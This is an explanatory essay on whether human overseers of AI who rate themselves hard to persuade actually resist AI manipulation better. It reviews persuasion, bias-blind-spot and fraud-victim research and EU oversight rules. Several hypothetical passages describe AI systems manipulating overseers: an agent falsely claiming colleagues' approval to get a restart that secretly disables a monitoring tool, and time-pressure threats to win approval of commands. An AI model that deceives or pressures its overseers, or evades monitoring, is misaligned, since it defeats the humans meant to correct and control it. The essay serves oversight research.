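# Does an overseer's self-rated resistance predict resistance to AI manipulation?

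## What a human overseer has to resist

A human overseer checks what an AI system produces or does, and has the power to approve, correct or stop it. Suppose an organisation has to choose between two similarly qualified candidates for an overseer post. The first says that nobody can talk her round, and that a chatbot certainly won't. The second says he isn't sure, and supposes that he can be persuaded like most people.

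Most employers would probably lean towards the first candidate, since AI systems can shift people's decisions and she sounds harder to shift. That choice is sensible only if how people rate their own resistance is related to how they behave when a system tries to steer them. But the words "confidence" and "resistance" are used for several different things, and a study of one may not apply to the others.

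### The work, and how a manipulated overseer gets it wrong

According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organisations typically give the oversight role either to domain experts, who know enough about the subject to judge an output, or to oversight experts, who are trained to spot AI failures. The tasks and the mistakes both differ a good deal.

Some overseers are raters who compare two responses from a model and mark the better one. The developer then trains the model on those marks. A manipulated rater picks a flattering or confident-sounding answer over the correct one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that kind of answer, so one rater's weakness can affect every later user.

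Other overseers approve actions. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) asks permission to delete a database or send a payment, and a manipulated approver agrees to something he would have refused if he had seen it described plainly. Auditors read the records afterwards. If the system's explanation of a strange entry persuades the auditor, he closes the case and probably nobody looks again. Others decide whether a model is ready for release, where one wrong approval can matter more than a thousand bad ratings. A system could also manipulate an overseer into rejecting sound work or ignoring a colleague's warning.

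Human oversight has a mixed record even without manipulation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) cites research in which people relied too heavily on automated outputs and missed errors, as well as cases in which operators caught the machine's mistakes.

### Manipulation and honest persuasion

Manipulation is covert influence that serves a hidden aim by exploiting a person's biases or feelings, a definition close to the one in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons that succeed only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. A manipulator bypasses that scrutiny. The paper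 treats deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, as a type of manipulation. Coercion, which removes options by force, is not manipulation, and neither is nudging, which changes how the options are laid out.

An AI agent asking for permission to restart a server could name the fault, show the log and disclose that users will lose access for four minutes. Or it could tell the overseer that two colleagues have already agreed and that he will be responsible for any delay, when the real purpose of the restart is to switch off a monitoring tool. The request is the same in both cases, so an overseer who looks only at the request will not see the difference.

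Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Every attempt at manipulation causes process harm, because the attempt itself undermines a person's reasoning. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the resulting change goes against the manipulated person's interests. This second definition fits a customer better than an overseer. An overseer who approves a bad payment may lose nothing personally, while the loss falls on whoever they were supposed to protect. For overseers, the outcome to look at is therefore the quality of the decision.

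An overseer who never changes their mind also fails. Part of the job is to accept good reasons, because the system may have found a real fault or may be right where the overseer's first guess was wrong. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, participants who talked to an honest assistant switched to the best available option in roughly three cases in ten, and anyone who refused to change their mind would have missed that gain. An organisation that wants every suggestion refused doesn't need an overseer, since it can leave the system switched off. The first candidate may mean that bad arguments don't persuade her, which is a valuable skill, but she may equally mean that no arguments do.

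### Three things called confidence

Self-rated resistance is a person's statement of how hard they are to persuade or deceive in general, made before they encounter the system. The first candidate gave one at her interview.

Judgement confidence is how sure a person is of a particular answer or decision, such as an approver's 80% confidence that a request is honest. It can rise and fall through the day as cases get easier or harder, while the person's self-rated resistance stays the same.

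A report after the event is a person's account of how much something influenced them, such as "the assistant made no difference to what I decided". People can be honestly mistaken about this, because manipulation is covert and they may not have noticed it.

The same overseer might call herself very hard to influence, feel only 60% sure about a given request, and later deny any influence on a decision that the system did in fact change. Researchers have studied all three kinds of self-report, often in separate fields, and a result about one doesn't carry over to another. For example, even if people were right more often on the answers they feel surest of, an employer would still not know whether people who think they are generally hard to fool are right more often than people who don't.

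Measured resistance is distinct from all three. It is how little a person's beliefs or actions change when someone tries to manipulate them, so measuring it requires an attempt at manipulation. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, for example, participants rated their belief on a topic from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model arguing for one side, and rated their belief again. The researchers then offered them a chance to act on their view, first by committing in principle and then with money. A control group read information cards slanted in the same way instead of having a conversation.

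Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because the model may have used honest arguments as well as manipulative ones. A participant who moved twenty points may have been manipulated or may have learned something, so the shift alone doesn't show whether that person listened carefully or is easy to manipulate.

### The validity coefficient

Psychologists who study hiring have a standard way to test whether a selection measure predicts job performance. They record candidates' scores on the measure, later record how well the same people do the job, and calculate the correlation between the two. This correlation, called the validity coefficient, runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means scores have no linear relationship with performance, and 1 means they have a perfect positive linear relationship. A negative value means people who score higher tend to do worse.

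A correlation is easier to understand as the chance of picking the better of two candidates. Suppose that scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and an employer always takes the candidate with the higher score. The chance that this candidate is also the better performer is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the validity coefficient and the arcsine is in radians. That is 50% with r = 0, about 53% with r = 0.1, about 60% with r = 0.3, and about 67% with r = 0.5. If r were −0.3, the more confident candidate would be the better performer only about 40% of the time, so the employer would do better to take the less confident one.

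Whether to believe the first candidate therefore depends on the validity coefficient of self-rated resistance, meaning how well it correlates with performance under attempted manipulation. That performance has to be measured by something other than self-report. A study might find that people who call themselves hard to persuade also say, after some encounter, that it did not persuade them. The correlation could be high, but it would mainly show that people describe themselves consistently.

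### Sensitivity and response bias

Refusing everything isn't good performance for an overseer, but signal detection theory supplies a definition of what is. Psychologists use the theory for tasks in which a person must pick out a signal from a background that resembles it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies it to monitoring AI systems, where the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. Finding them depends partly on the overseer's attention, motivation and training, and partly on conditions that choosing a different overseer won't fix, such as a bad interface or too little time.

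Applied to manipulation, the theory needs two figures. The hit rate is the share of manipulative messages that the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest messages that the overseer flags by mistake. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If the two rates are equal, d′ is 0 and the overseer cannot tell manipulation from honesty, however many messages they flag.

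Response bias is a person's general tendency to be suspicious or trusting, whatever the message. A common measure is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. A negative c means the person leans towards flagging messages, and a positive c means they lean towards letting them pass.

Here are invented results for the two candidates, each of whom has judged 100 manipulative and 100 honest messages.

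| | Manipulative messages flagged | Honest messages flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate who says nobody can talk her round | 90 | 70 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Candidate who is unsure | 70 | 20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |

She catches more manipulation than he does, but largely because she flags most messages. He is much better at telling manipulative messages from the rest. Her false alarms become a practical problem when manipulation is rare. Among 1,000 messages of which 10 are manipulative, she would catch 9 and raise 693 false alarms, while he would catch 7 and raise 198. Colleagues who receive 693 false alarms will probably stop reading them.

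With these figures, her statement at the interview would be true in one sense, because she is hard to persuade. Her self-rating would accurately describe her response bias, but the employer would have mistaken it for a description of her sensitivity.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act specifies the qualities that overseers of "high-risk" systems should have. These systems include ones used in hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Article 14, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26, on the European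 Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

Neither article mentions manipulation of the overseer. Over-reliance is a habit of the person and can occur with a system that has no aim, whereas a manipulative system actively influences the person. Someone who has learned to double-check a system's calculations may still give in to its flattery. The Act does address manipulation elsewhere. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists harmful AI-based manipulation among the practices banned since February 2025, but the ban doesn't help an employer find people who could resist a manipulative system.

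An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. The duties for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules now start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues.

### Whether official guidance says how to measure competence

The Act doesn't define "necessary competence" or set a measure for it. Its separate duty on AI literacy, Article 4, is no stricter. In questions and answers from before the 2026 amendment, the Commission states that employers don't have to measure what their staff know about AI and don't need a certificate, but that asking staff to read the instructions may not be enough. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, reproduces these answers on its *Article 4* page.

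Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why testing human oversight is difficult. A checklist is cheap, but an auditor can tick "has been made aware of automation bias" without learning whether the overseer catches any errors. Researchers can measure this directly by having overseers monitor a system for a while and counting the bad outputs they detect, but small firms may be unable to afford such a test, and the results may not hold in another setting. Without testable standards, Langer and colleagues warn, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

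Standards bodies are working to fill the gap. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a European draft on human oversight that was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. According to DIN's summary, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and it covers terminology, requirements and guidance for oversight in general.

Two non-binding documents come closer to a measurement. In a guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025) proposes a "forced error" mode, which makes a system deliberately produce some wrong outputs in a test environment so that the deployer can see whether people notice. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA lists overconfidence among the things the exercise should reveal, and recommends that deployers look for it in people's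 behaviour. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, goes further in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It recommends writing a matrix of the competences to look for in candidates, periodically testing how operators decide without the system's help, and regularly injecting artificial anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly each operator responds.

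An employer would learn far more from the tests in either document than from an interview, but those tests measure whether overseers catch errors, such as a wrong insulin dose, rather than whether they resist an AI that argues for its output. Neither document sets a pass mark. The EDPS suggests tracking the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. An overseer who overrides everything would score very well on both, so an employer who uses these measures would also have to count how often people reject correct outputs. Employers could also stage tests that include manipulation, but neither document describes one.

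## What people report when asked how persuadable they are

Asking candidates how hard they are to manipulate costs far less than staging a test, and most people can answer readily. Since the 1940s, researchers have asked people how easily they are influenced by news, advertising, scams and gifts. In nearly every case, people have described themselves as harder to influence than other people.

### The third-person effect

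Davison (1983), in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, named the third-person effect, the tendency to think that a persuasive message influences other people more than oneself. Monck, in *The Third Person Effect*, recounts one of Davison's examples, a pair of American surveys from 1945. Nearly four in five respondents said the mass killings of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitudes towards Jews in the United States. But when one of the surveys asked about other people, over half expected attitudes to change.

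*Why I am less persuaded than you* (Douglas, Sutton and Stathi, 2010) reports that more than a hundred studies had found that people think they are less easily persuaded than others. In the paper's own experiment, 132 students looked at six adverts that relied on celebrities and attractive models. Some students rated how much the adverts would influence them, and the rest rated how much the adverts would influence their classmates. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 1.53 for the students themselves and 3.03 for their classmates.

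Douglas and colleagues had also asked 100 psychology students how people who are persuaded by advertising differ from people who are immune to it. The students most often described persuadable people as vulnerable, uncritical, weak-minded and impressionable, and immune people as strong-minded, independent, intelligent and critical. Admitting to being persuadable therefore means accepting the less flattering description.

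On average, students in these studies rated themselves as less persuadable than the average student, which can't be true of the group as a whole. They might judge themselves correctly but overestimate how persuadable others are, in which case an employer could take a self-rating more or less at face value. Or they might underestimate the effect of persuasion on themselves, a possibility Davison raised at the end of his article.

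### Reported change against actual change

To find out which rating is wrong, researchers need to know how much people really changed. *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2004) measured this with the same questions it used for people's own estimates, so the figures were directly comparable.

In Study 1, students in New Zealand rated their agreement with six statements about gun control on a seven-point scale, then guessed how their classmates would answer. A week later, 65 of them read a text from a pro-gun website. They then rated the same statements according to how they felt now, how they had felt before reading, and how they thought their classmates felt at each of those times.

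This gives three measures of change. Actual change is a student's view now minus the view recorded a week earlier. Reported change is the view now minus the view the student remembers having had. Attributed change is the same difference, using the student's estimates of classmates' views. Because the classmates were also the participants, the class's actual change is the correct value for both reported and attributed change.

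Study 2 repeated the exercise with 87 students and a text defending fossil fuels. Douglas and Sutton randomly assigned some students to a control group that read nothing, and took the difference between the groups as the actual change instead of testing everyone twice. Study 3 used the same design with 92 friends and relatives of students and a text against fossil fuels.

| | Actual change | Change people reported in themselves | Change they attributed to others |
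|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, pro-gun text | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Study 2, text for fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Study 3, text against fossil fuels | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

In all three studies, people reported significantly less change in themselves than had occurred. Their estimates of change in other people did not differ significantly from the actual change, but the samples were so small that this is weak evidence of accuracy. Students also misjudged their classmates' starting positions. In Study 1 they estimated the class average before the text at 3.75, when it was 2.67. They were better at guessing how much others would change than where others had started.

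The readers in Study 3 admitted to more change than the others, perhaps because turning against fossil fuels seemed respectable, but they still reported only about three-fifths of their actual change.

Douglas and Sutton favour faulty memory as the explanation. In Study 1 the average student started at 2.67 and ended at 3.11, but remembered having started at 3.04, so the students remembered only a small part of the shift. They didn't make this mistake about their classmates, so they could see that their classmates had changed. Study 2 gives weaker support, because the remembered views were only marginally more favourable to fossil fuels than the control group's. The question in Study 1 was also ambiguous, since "before reading the material" could mean a week before or a minute before.

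If this explanation is right, an overseer who checks for manipulation by asking himself whether he has changed his mind will often sincerely answer no even when he has. He would do better to write down his verdict before reading the system's argument, since the note won't change when his opinion does.

### Two questions about the same influence

Douglas and Sutton also asked participants directly how much the text would influence them and how much it would influence others. This gave two measures of each person's third-person effect, one from the direct question and one from the remembered and current attitudes. The two measures should agree because both concern the same person and the same text.

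The two measures were unrelated in Study 1, with a correlation of −0.06. The correlation was 0.40 in Study 2 and 0.05 in Study 3. Douglas and Sutton put most trust in the Study 2 figure, because the direct question in Study 1 hadn't specified a direction of influence and the participants in Study 3 had to judge a vague group of strangers. Even so, 0.40 is modest for two measures of the same thing taken in one sitting. An employer who asked "Are you easily influenced?" might rank candidates quite differently from one who asked "How often does an argument change your mind?"

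### Predicting one's own response to a scam

The participants in those studies were describing a text they had just read, whereas a candidate at an interview has to predict how she would respond to something that hasn't happened yet. E. Blair Cox and colleagues at New York University asked people for something closer to that prediction in a series of experiments on phishing, the use of fake emails to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. Reynolds (2020) describes one of these experiments in *We think we're better than others at avoiding online scams*. In it, 146 participants read 12 emails based on real scams. Some estimated how likely they were to do what each email asked, and others estimated this for a student of the same age and gender at the same university. Everyone also saw a base rate, the percentage of similar students who had fallen for such a request.

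Participants thought they were less likely to respond to the emails than someone similar to them. This difference vanished when the researchers described the emails as legitimate offers, so participants were claiming to click less often on dangerous emails specifically.

*Misdiagnosing Our Cyberhealth*, a Scientific American article by one of the researchers, reports a further study of 432 adults. On average, people put their own chance of responding at 13% and another person's at about 19%. For every 10-point rise in the base rate, predictions about others rose by 8 points and predictions about oneself by only 3.5. Eye tracking showed that participants glanced at the base rates 12% less often when predicting their own behaviour.

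It is partly reasonable for people to give base rates less weight when predicting their own behaviour, because they know more about their own habits than about a stranger's. Someone who never opens attachments is right to ignore the average for other people. But if nearly everyone does this in their own favour, their predictions of their own risk will be too low overall. The participants only made predictions, so we can't tell which of them were wrong. An employer is also unlikely to correct a candidate's self-rating by telling her how often other overseers give in, since she would probably apply the figure to them and not to herself.

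### The bias blind spot

People also rate themselves as less prone than others to biases in their own thinking. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. Because Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their own classmates. The gap was smaller, at 5.05 against 5.85. Travellers at San Francisco airport also rated themselves as less biased than the other travellers there that day.

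The same people made no such claim about procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. If anything, the second class thought themselves slightly worse than their classmates. Pronin and colleagues argue that people notice these failings, at the time or soon after, but can't detect their biases by introspection. Manipulation is covert, so it probably belongs with the biases, and a candidate who knows that she procrastinates may still not know how often she has been manipulated.

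Warning people about a bias does little to correct their self-ratings. In another study, Pronin and colleagues had 91 students rate themselves against other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, only 24% thought they had rated themselves too generously, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of the 79 were presumably better than average, but there can't have been enough of them to justify those answers.

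### Doctors and drug company gifts

Overseers are often experts, and an employer might expect experts to be better at judging how persuadable they are. Doctors are a useful test case because drug companies try to influence their prescribing with meals, samples and gifts, and researchers can check what they prescribe.

In *Of principles and pens* (2001), 105 junior doctors at an American hospital programme answered a confidential survey. 61% said that promotions and contacts with the drug industry did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought that other physicians were equally unaffected. If these doctors resembled other doctors, the two answers can't both be right. Their principles were also a poor guide to their behaviour, since all 13 who considered free conference lunches inappropriate had accepted one.

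Japanese doctors gave similar answers two decades later. In *Public perceptions of physician-pharmaceutical industry relationships and trust in physicians*, 10.5% of 1,636 physicians thought restaurant meals from drug companies were influential, compared with 56.2% of 1,000 members of the public.

Prescribing records support the public's view. In a review described in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Researchers Review Physician Prescribing Practices Across a Wide Range of Specialties*, 89 of 101 analyses linked industry payments to more prescribing of the company's drug, higher costs or more use of branded drugs. Such a link could also arise if companies pay doctors who already like their products, so several studies have used methods designed to separate cause from correlation. According to *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, these studies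 strongly suggest that the payments change what doctors prescribe.

The records and the surveys cover different people, so we can't tell which doctors were mistaken, and a particular doctor who denied any influence may have been right. But medical training clearly doesn't stop doctors as a group from thinking they are immune, and there is no obvious reason why technical training would stop overseers from thinking the same.

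### Average error and rank order

Most of the results above concern averages, but an employer choosing between candidates needs to know only which of them are more resistant. Self-ratings may still help with that.

In this invented example, ten candidates at each of two offices rate their own resistance from 0 to 100, then take a test that measures it on the same scale. In the first office, every candidate overrates their resistance by exactly 20 points. In the second, candidates overrate theirs by 20 points on average, but the amount varies from 2 to 38.

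| Candidate | Measured resistance | Self-rating, first office | Self-rating, second office |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 78 |
| B | 42 | 62 | 76 |
| C | 44 | 64 | 74 |
| D | 46 | 66 | 72 |
| E | 48 | 68 | 70 |
| F | 50 | 70 | 68 |
| G | 52 | 72 | 66 |
| H | 54 | 74 | 64 |
| I | 56 | 76 | 62 |
| J | 58 | 78 | 60 |

Average overconfidence is the same in both offices, but the correlation between self-rated and measured resistance is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. An employer who hires the most confident candidate would therefore get J, the most resistant, in the first office and A, the least resistant, in the second.

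Real candidates will fall somewhere in between. If the amount by which people overrate themselves is unrelated to their real resistance, the correlation is:

r = 1/√(1 + k²)

Here k is the standard deviation of the overrating divided by the standard deviation of measured resistance. The average overrating doesn't affect r. If overrating varies as much between people as resistance does, k is 1 and r is 0.71, which would make self-ratings an excellent selection measure. If it varies three times as much, r falls to about 0.32, and the more confident of two candidates is the more resistant about 60% of the time. If the least resistant people overrate themselves most, r is lower still and may be negative. This is a real possibility. In work by Sagarin and others, cited by Douglas and colleagues, people who thought themselves invulnerable to advertising were less likely to resist it.

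Even when everyone overrates themselves by the same amount, a scale with an upper limit can hide differences between the people near the top. If the form in the first office stopped at 70, candidates F to J would all give the same answer, and the employer couldn't rank them. The junior doctors' answers clustered in a similar way, with 61% giving the same reply.

Douglas and Sutton had both reported and actual change for every student in Study 1, but they don't give the correlation between the two, which would show how well the students' reports ranked them by actual change. They couldn't have calculated this correlation in Study 2, because they measured actual change there as a difference between two groups.

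Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, built a questionnaire covering 14 biases and scored each person by how much less biased they claimed to be than the average American. Across 661 adults, the average gap was 1.48 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.95, so some people saw themselves as far less biased than others did. The scores were also stable. When 83 people from an earlier sample retook the questionnaire eight days later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.80.

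A score that differs between people and is stable over time could in principle rank them. But when Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 participants six tests of decision-making, such as whether they could ignore money already spent, people who rated themselves much less biased than others did about as well as people who didn't. The correlations between test performance and how much less biased participants considered themselves ranged from 0.02 to 0.14 and averaged 0.08. With only 100 participants, a correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value between about −0.12 and 0.27, so the study may have missed a modest relationship. The result is only suggestive for overseers because nobody was trying to manipulate the participants.

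The questionnaire did predict how people treated advice. In another of the experiments, participants estimated the weights of 30 household objects from pictures, saw somebody else's estimate, and could then revise their own. Those who scored well above average on the blind spot questionnaire moved about 16% of the way towards the advice, and those who scored well below average moved about 22%. An employer who saw only the smaller movement might call it resistance, but because the advice was honest, it looks more like the general reluctance to be influenced that the first candidate may have been describing.

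### When the person wants the job

The people in these studies had little to gain from a flattering answer, so their answers were probably mostly sincere. Douglas and Sutton's students answered anonymously and received a small sweet, and the airport travellers got a lottery ticket. Scopelliti and colleagues found that the blind spot was unrelated to a standard measure of how much people tailor their answers to win approval.

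An applicant has a salary at stake and can easily guess which answer the employer wants. If interviewers share the associations that Douglas and colleagues recorded, an applicant who admits to being persuadable also risks sounding weak-minded. An applicant's self-rating may therefore combine the sincere inflation that appears in anonymous surveys with deliberate exaggeration.

Deliberate exaggeration can change how applicants rank because some exaggerate much more than others. Suppose that real resistance and sincere overrating are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Self-ratings would then have a correlation of 0.71 with real resistance. If deliberate exaggeration adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation drops to 0.41, and the employer would be selecting partly for willingness to exaggerate. The second candidate, who said at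 his interview that he can probably be persuaded like most people, may be no easier to manipulate than the first, only more candid.

Psychologists can detect some exaggeration by asking people about things that don't exist. In the over-claiming test that Scopelliti and colleagues used, people rate their familiarity with a list of names and terms, some of them invented. A list might include plate tectonics, which is real, and "plates of parallax", which is not. People who claimed more familiarity tended to have a larger bias blind spot, with a correlation of 0.25. An employer could similarly mix invented manipulation techniques with real ones. A candidate who claims to know an invented technique well is probably inflating her other answers too, but a candidate who claims to know only the real ones may still be easy to manipulate.

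## What studies of fraud victims say about confidence

Fraud victims usually lost money, whereas the people who rated adverts and biases in the studies above lost nothing if they were wrong about themselves. A fraudster also works much as a manipulative AI system would, hiding the real aim and using fear, flattery or time pressure to make the target act. If people who think they are hard to fool are defrauded more often than others, an employer has a reason to worry about the first candidate.

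*The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology of fraud, warns that people who feel confident about handling scams may be overconfident and lower their guard. The studies behind this warning used "confidence" to mean quite different things, and few asked people to rate their own resistance.

### How invulnerable people feel

In February 2016 the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles complaints about businesses, surveyed 2,021 adults in the United States and Canada. Respondents saw pairs of opposite descriptions and picked the one more likely to fit a scam victim. Fletcher and Pessanha's *Cracking the Invulnerability Illusion* reports that 83% picked "others" over "me". Large majorities also picked people over 65 and people of low intelligence, but the respondents who had lost money to a scam in the past year were younger and better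 educated than the full sample.

Psychologists call this perceived invulnerability, the belief that a harm that happens to others is unlikely to happen to oneself. But it is hard to say how many of the 83% were mistaken. A respondent could choose "others" simply because it covers hundreds of millions of people, while "me" covers one. Fletcher and Pessanha also cite an estimate that 17% of people fall victim each year, so most people who expect not to fall victim in the next year will be right.

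Fletcher and Pessanha don't compare how often people who chose "others" and people who chose "me" lost money, so we can't tell from their work whether the belief is dangerous. The question would be a poor way to choose between candidates anyway, since about eight in ten would give the same answer.

### Confidence among victims and non-victims

Gamble, Boyle and colleagues (2014) compared fraud victims with non-victims in *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud Among Older Americans*. They studied 787 people without dementia, with an average age of 82, from a long-running project on ageing in Chicago. Participants answered nine questions about finance, such as what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise, and after each answer rated their confidence that it was right from 0 (not at all) to 3 (extremely). The overconfidence score is the sum of a person's confidence ratings on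 the questions they got wrong. Participants also said each year whether they had been a victim of financial fraud, and 93 said yes at least once.

The victims' average overconfidence score was 4.89, compared with 4.08 for non-victims. After adjusting for age, Gamble and colleagues estimate that the odds of being a victim were 26% higher for each standard deviation of overconfidence. For an average participant, a one-standard-deviation increase would raise the chance of being a victim from about 12% to 14%. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen victim would have a higher score than a randomly chosen non-victim only about 56% of the time.

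Neither confidence nor knowledge alone significantly predicted fraud, but the combination did, and the paper's averages suggest why. Victims and non-victims were about equally confident in their correct answers, at roughly 2.3 out of 3, but victims were more confident in their wrong answers, averaging about 1.8 compared with about 1.5 for non-victims. Victims seem to have been slightly worse at noticing when they didn't know something.

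This result concerns confidence in financial judgement. Gamble and colleagues didn't ask participants how hard they were to deceive, so the result doesn't directly bear on the first candidate's claim.

The same team reported in *Aging, Financial Literacy, and Fraud* (2013) that financial literacy and general self-confidence fell as people's cognition declined, but confidence in managing their own finances did not. An overseer whose skills have declined might likewise remain just as confident in them.

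*Personal, environmental and behavioral predictors associated with online fraud victimization among adults* (Balakrishnan, Ahhmed and Basheer, 2025) reports a survey of 820 Malaysian adults, most of them students. One scale combines three statements closer to what an interviewer might hear, including "I will never fall victim as I am always careful". Each extra point on the scale was associated with 45% higher odds of having been a victim of online fraud, and a second survey of 629 people gave a consistent result. The paper calls this scale "Overconfidence", but it measures only confidence because the study had no test of skill to compare it with. The study also counted data breaches as fraud, and a breach can expose the data of someone who was never deceived.

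People who scored higher on another scale in the same survey, which includes the statement "I am easily manipulated by others", were also more likely to have been victims. The first candidate would presumably agree that she will never fall victim, which would count against her, and deny that she is easily manipulated, which would count in her favour. Perhaps some victims agreed that they were easily manipulated because they had learned it from being defrauded.

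The question closest to a rating of one's own resistance is in *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* (Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues, 2022), which asked people to rate from 0 to 3 how far the statement "I am confident that I will not be scammed" applied to them. The 56 victims, who had all reported a fraud to the police in Kyoto, rated how they had felt before the fraud and averaged 2.20. The 99 non-victims averaged 1.37. Each extra point was associated with about three times the odds of being a victim. This relationship is far stronger than the others, but the victims were recalling their earlier confidence after they had lost the money.

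An experiment can avoid relying on memory. In *Mass-Market Consumer Fraud*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, Anderson (2016) showed members of an internet panel mock adverts for a weight-loss product, a job opportunity and a Caribbean holiday. Some made claims so outrageous that probably only a fraudster would make them. Overconfidence was one of the characteristics associated with finding these adverts very credible or being very likely to buy. Anderson warns that such correlations do not establish a cause. Many of the same characteristics were also associated with how people judged the more plausible adverts, so some participants may have been readier to believe any advert. In signal detection theory, that would be a difference in response bias, not sensitivity.

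Hanoch and colleagues also cite Scheibe and colleagues (2014) for the claim that confident older adults more readily believed deceptive telemarketing pitches. That study was a field experiment testing whether warnings protect people from a mock phone scam. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, all the participants had fallen for telemarketing scams before. A sample of only past victims can't show whether confident people are more likely to become victims in the first place.

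### Education, financial literacy and false security

Hanoch and colleagues found no consistent evidence that education or knowledge of the subject protects people from fraud, so these may not be reliable alternatives to self-ratings for an employer choosing among candidates. In some studies, less educated people were more vulnerable. In a survey of nearly 30,000 Europeans, better-educated people had experienced more fraud. Other researchers found no difference by education.

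The findings on financial literacy conflict even when they come from the same data. Three teams analysed the China Household Finance Survey. The first found that people with higher financial literacy were better at detecting fraud, the second found that they were more likely to be victims, and the third found a U-shaped relationship between literacy and victimisation.

Part of the disagreement may arise because detecting a fraud and falling victim to one are different outcomes. Engels, Kumar and Philip (2019), in *Financial Literacy and Fraud Detection*, found that people with more financial knowledge were more likely to detect fraud. Researchers who ask people whether they have been defrauded can identify only the victims who recognised the fraud, so they record anyone who never noticed it as a non-victim.

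Another explanation from Hanoch and colleagues is that knowledge gives people a false sense of security. People feel able to spot a fraud, so they pay less attention to the warning signs. This requires knowledge to raise confidence and confidence to reduce vigilance. The review cites some support for the first step, including a study in which more educated people were more confident about detecting misinformation but no better at it.

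The evidence for the second step is thinner. In *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims*, Rand, McCrae and Martin (2025) found that overconfident investors resembled fraud victims in several ways, such as their comfort with high risks. Yet overconfident investors favoured background checks on investment professionals, while financially literate investors did not. This surprised Rand and colleagues, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that overconfident people are less vigilant, at least when it comes to checking investment professionals.

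Fraudsters may also seek out people with money, who tend to be better educated. A Dutch study in the review found that people with more education encountered more fraud attempts of several kinds. If they lose money more often because they encounter more attempts, we can't infer from their education how well they resist each one.

A scam can also work on someone who knows enough to see through it. Hanoch and colleagues describe a 46-year-old dentist who got a call from a man posing as a police officer. The caller threatened to arrest him for missing jury duty, which he really had missed, and told him to pay the fine in gift cards. The dentist bought $400 worth and was queuing to buy $400 more when a shop assistant intervened. He presumably knew that courts don't take gift cards, but he was too frightened to think about it. An overseer who knows databases well could make the same kind of mistake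 if an AI agent told him that the company would lose its records unless he approved a command within a minute.

### Confidence before and after the fraud

Most of these studies measured confidence after the fraud, but an employer needs to know what confidence predicts when it is measured beforehand. Fraud can change how confident people are. Ueno and colleagues asked victims how confident they were now and how confident they had been before the fraud, and the average fell from 2.20 to 1.82. A survey that asked only about present confidence would therefore underestimate how confident victims had been.

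Memory could produce an error in the other direction. A person who has just lost her savings may remember having been surer than she was, because that would explain the shock. Douglas and Sutton's students misremembered their own opinions after only a week, so the figure of 2.20 may not be reliable either. We can't tell which error is larger.

The timing was better in the Chicago study, where Gamble and colleagues measured overconfidence in each participant's first survey and 62 of the 93 victims reported a fraud only in a later one. But the other 31 had already reported a fraud in the first survey, and Gamble and colleagues don't give a separate overconfidence result for the 62.

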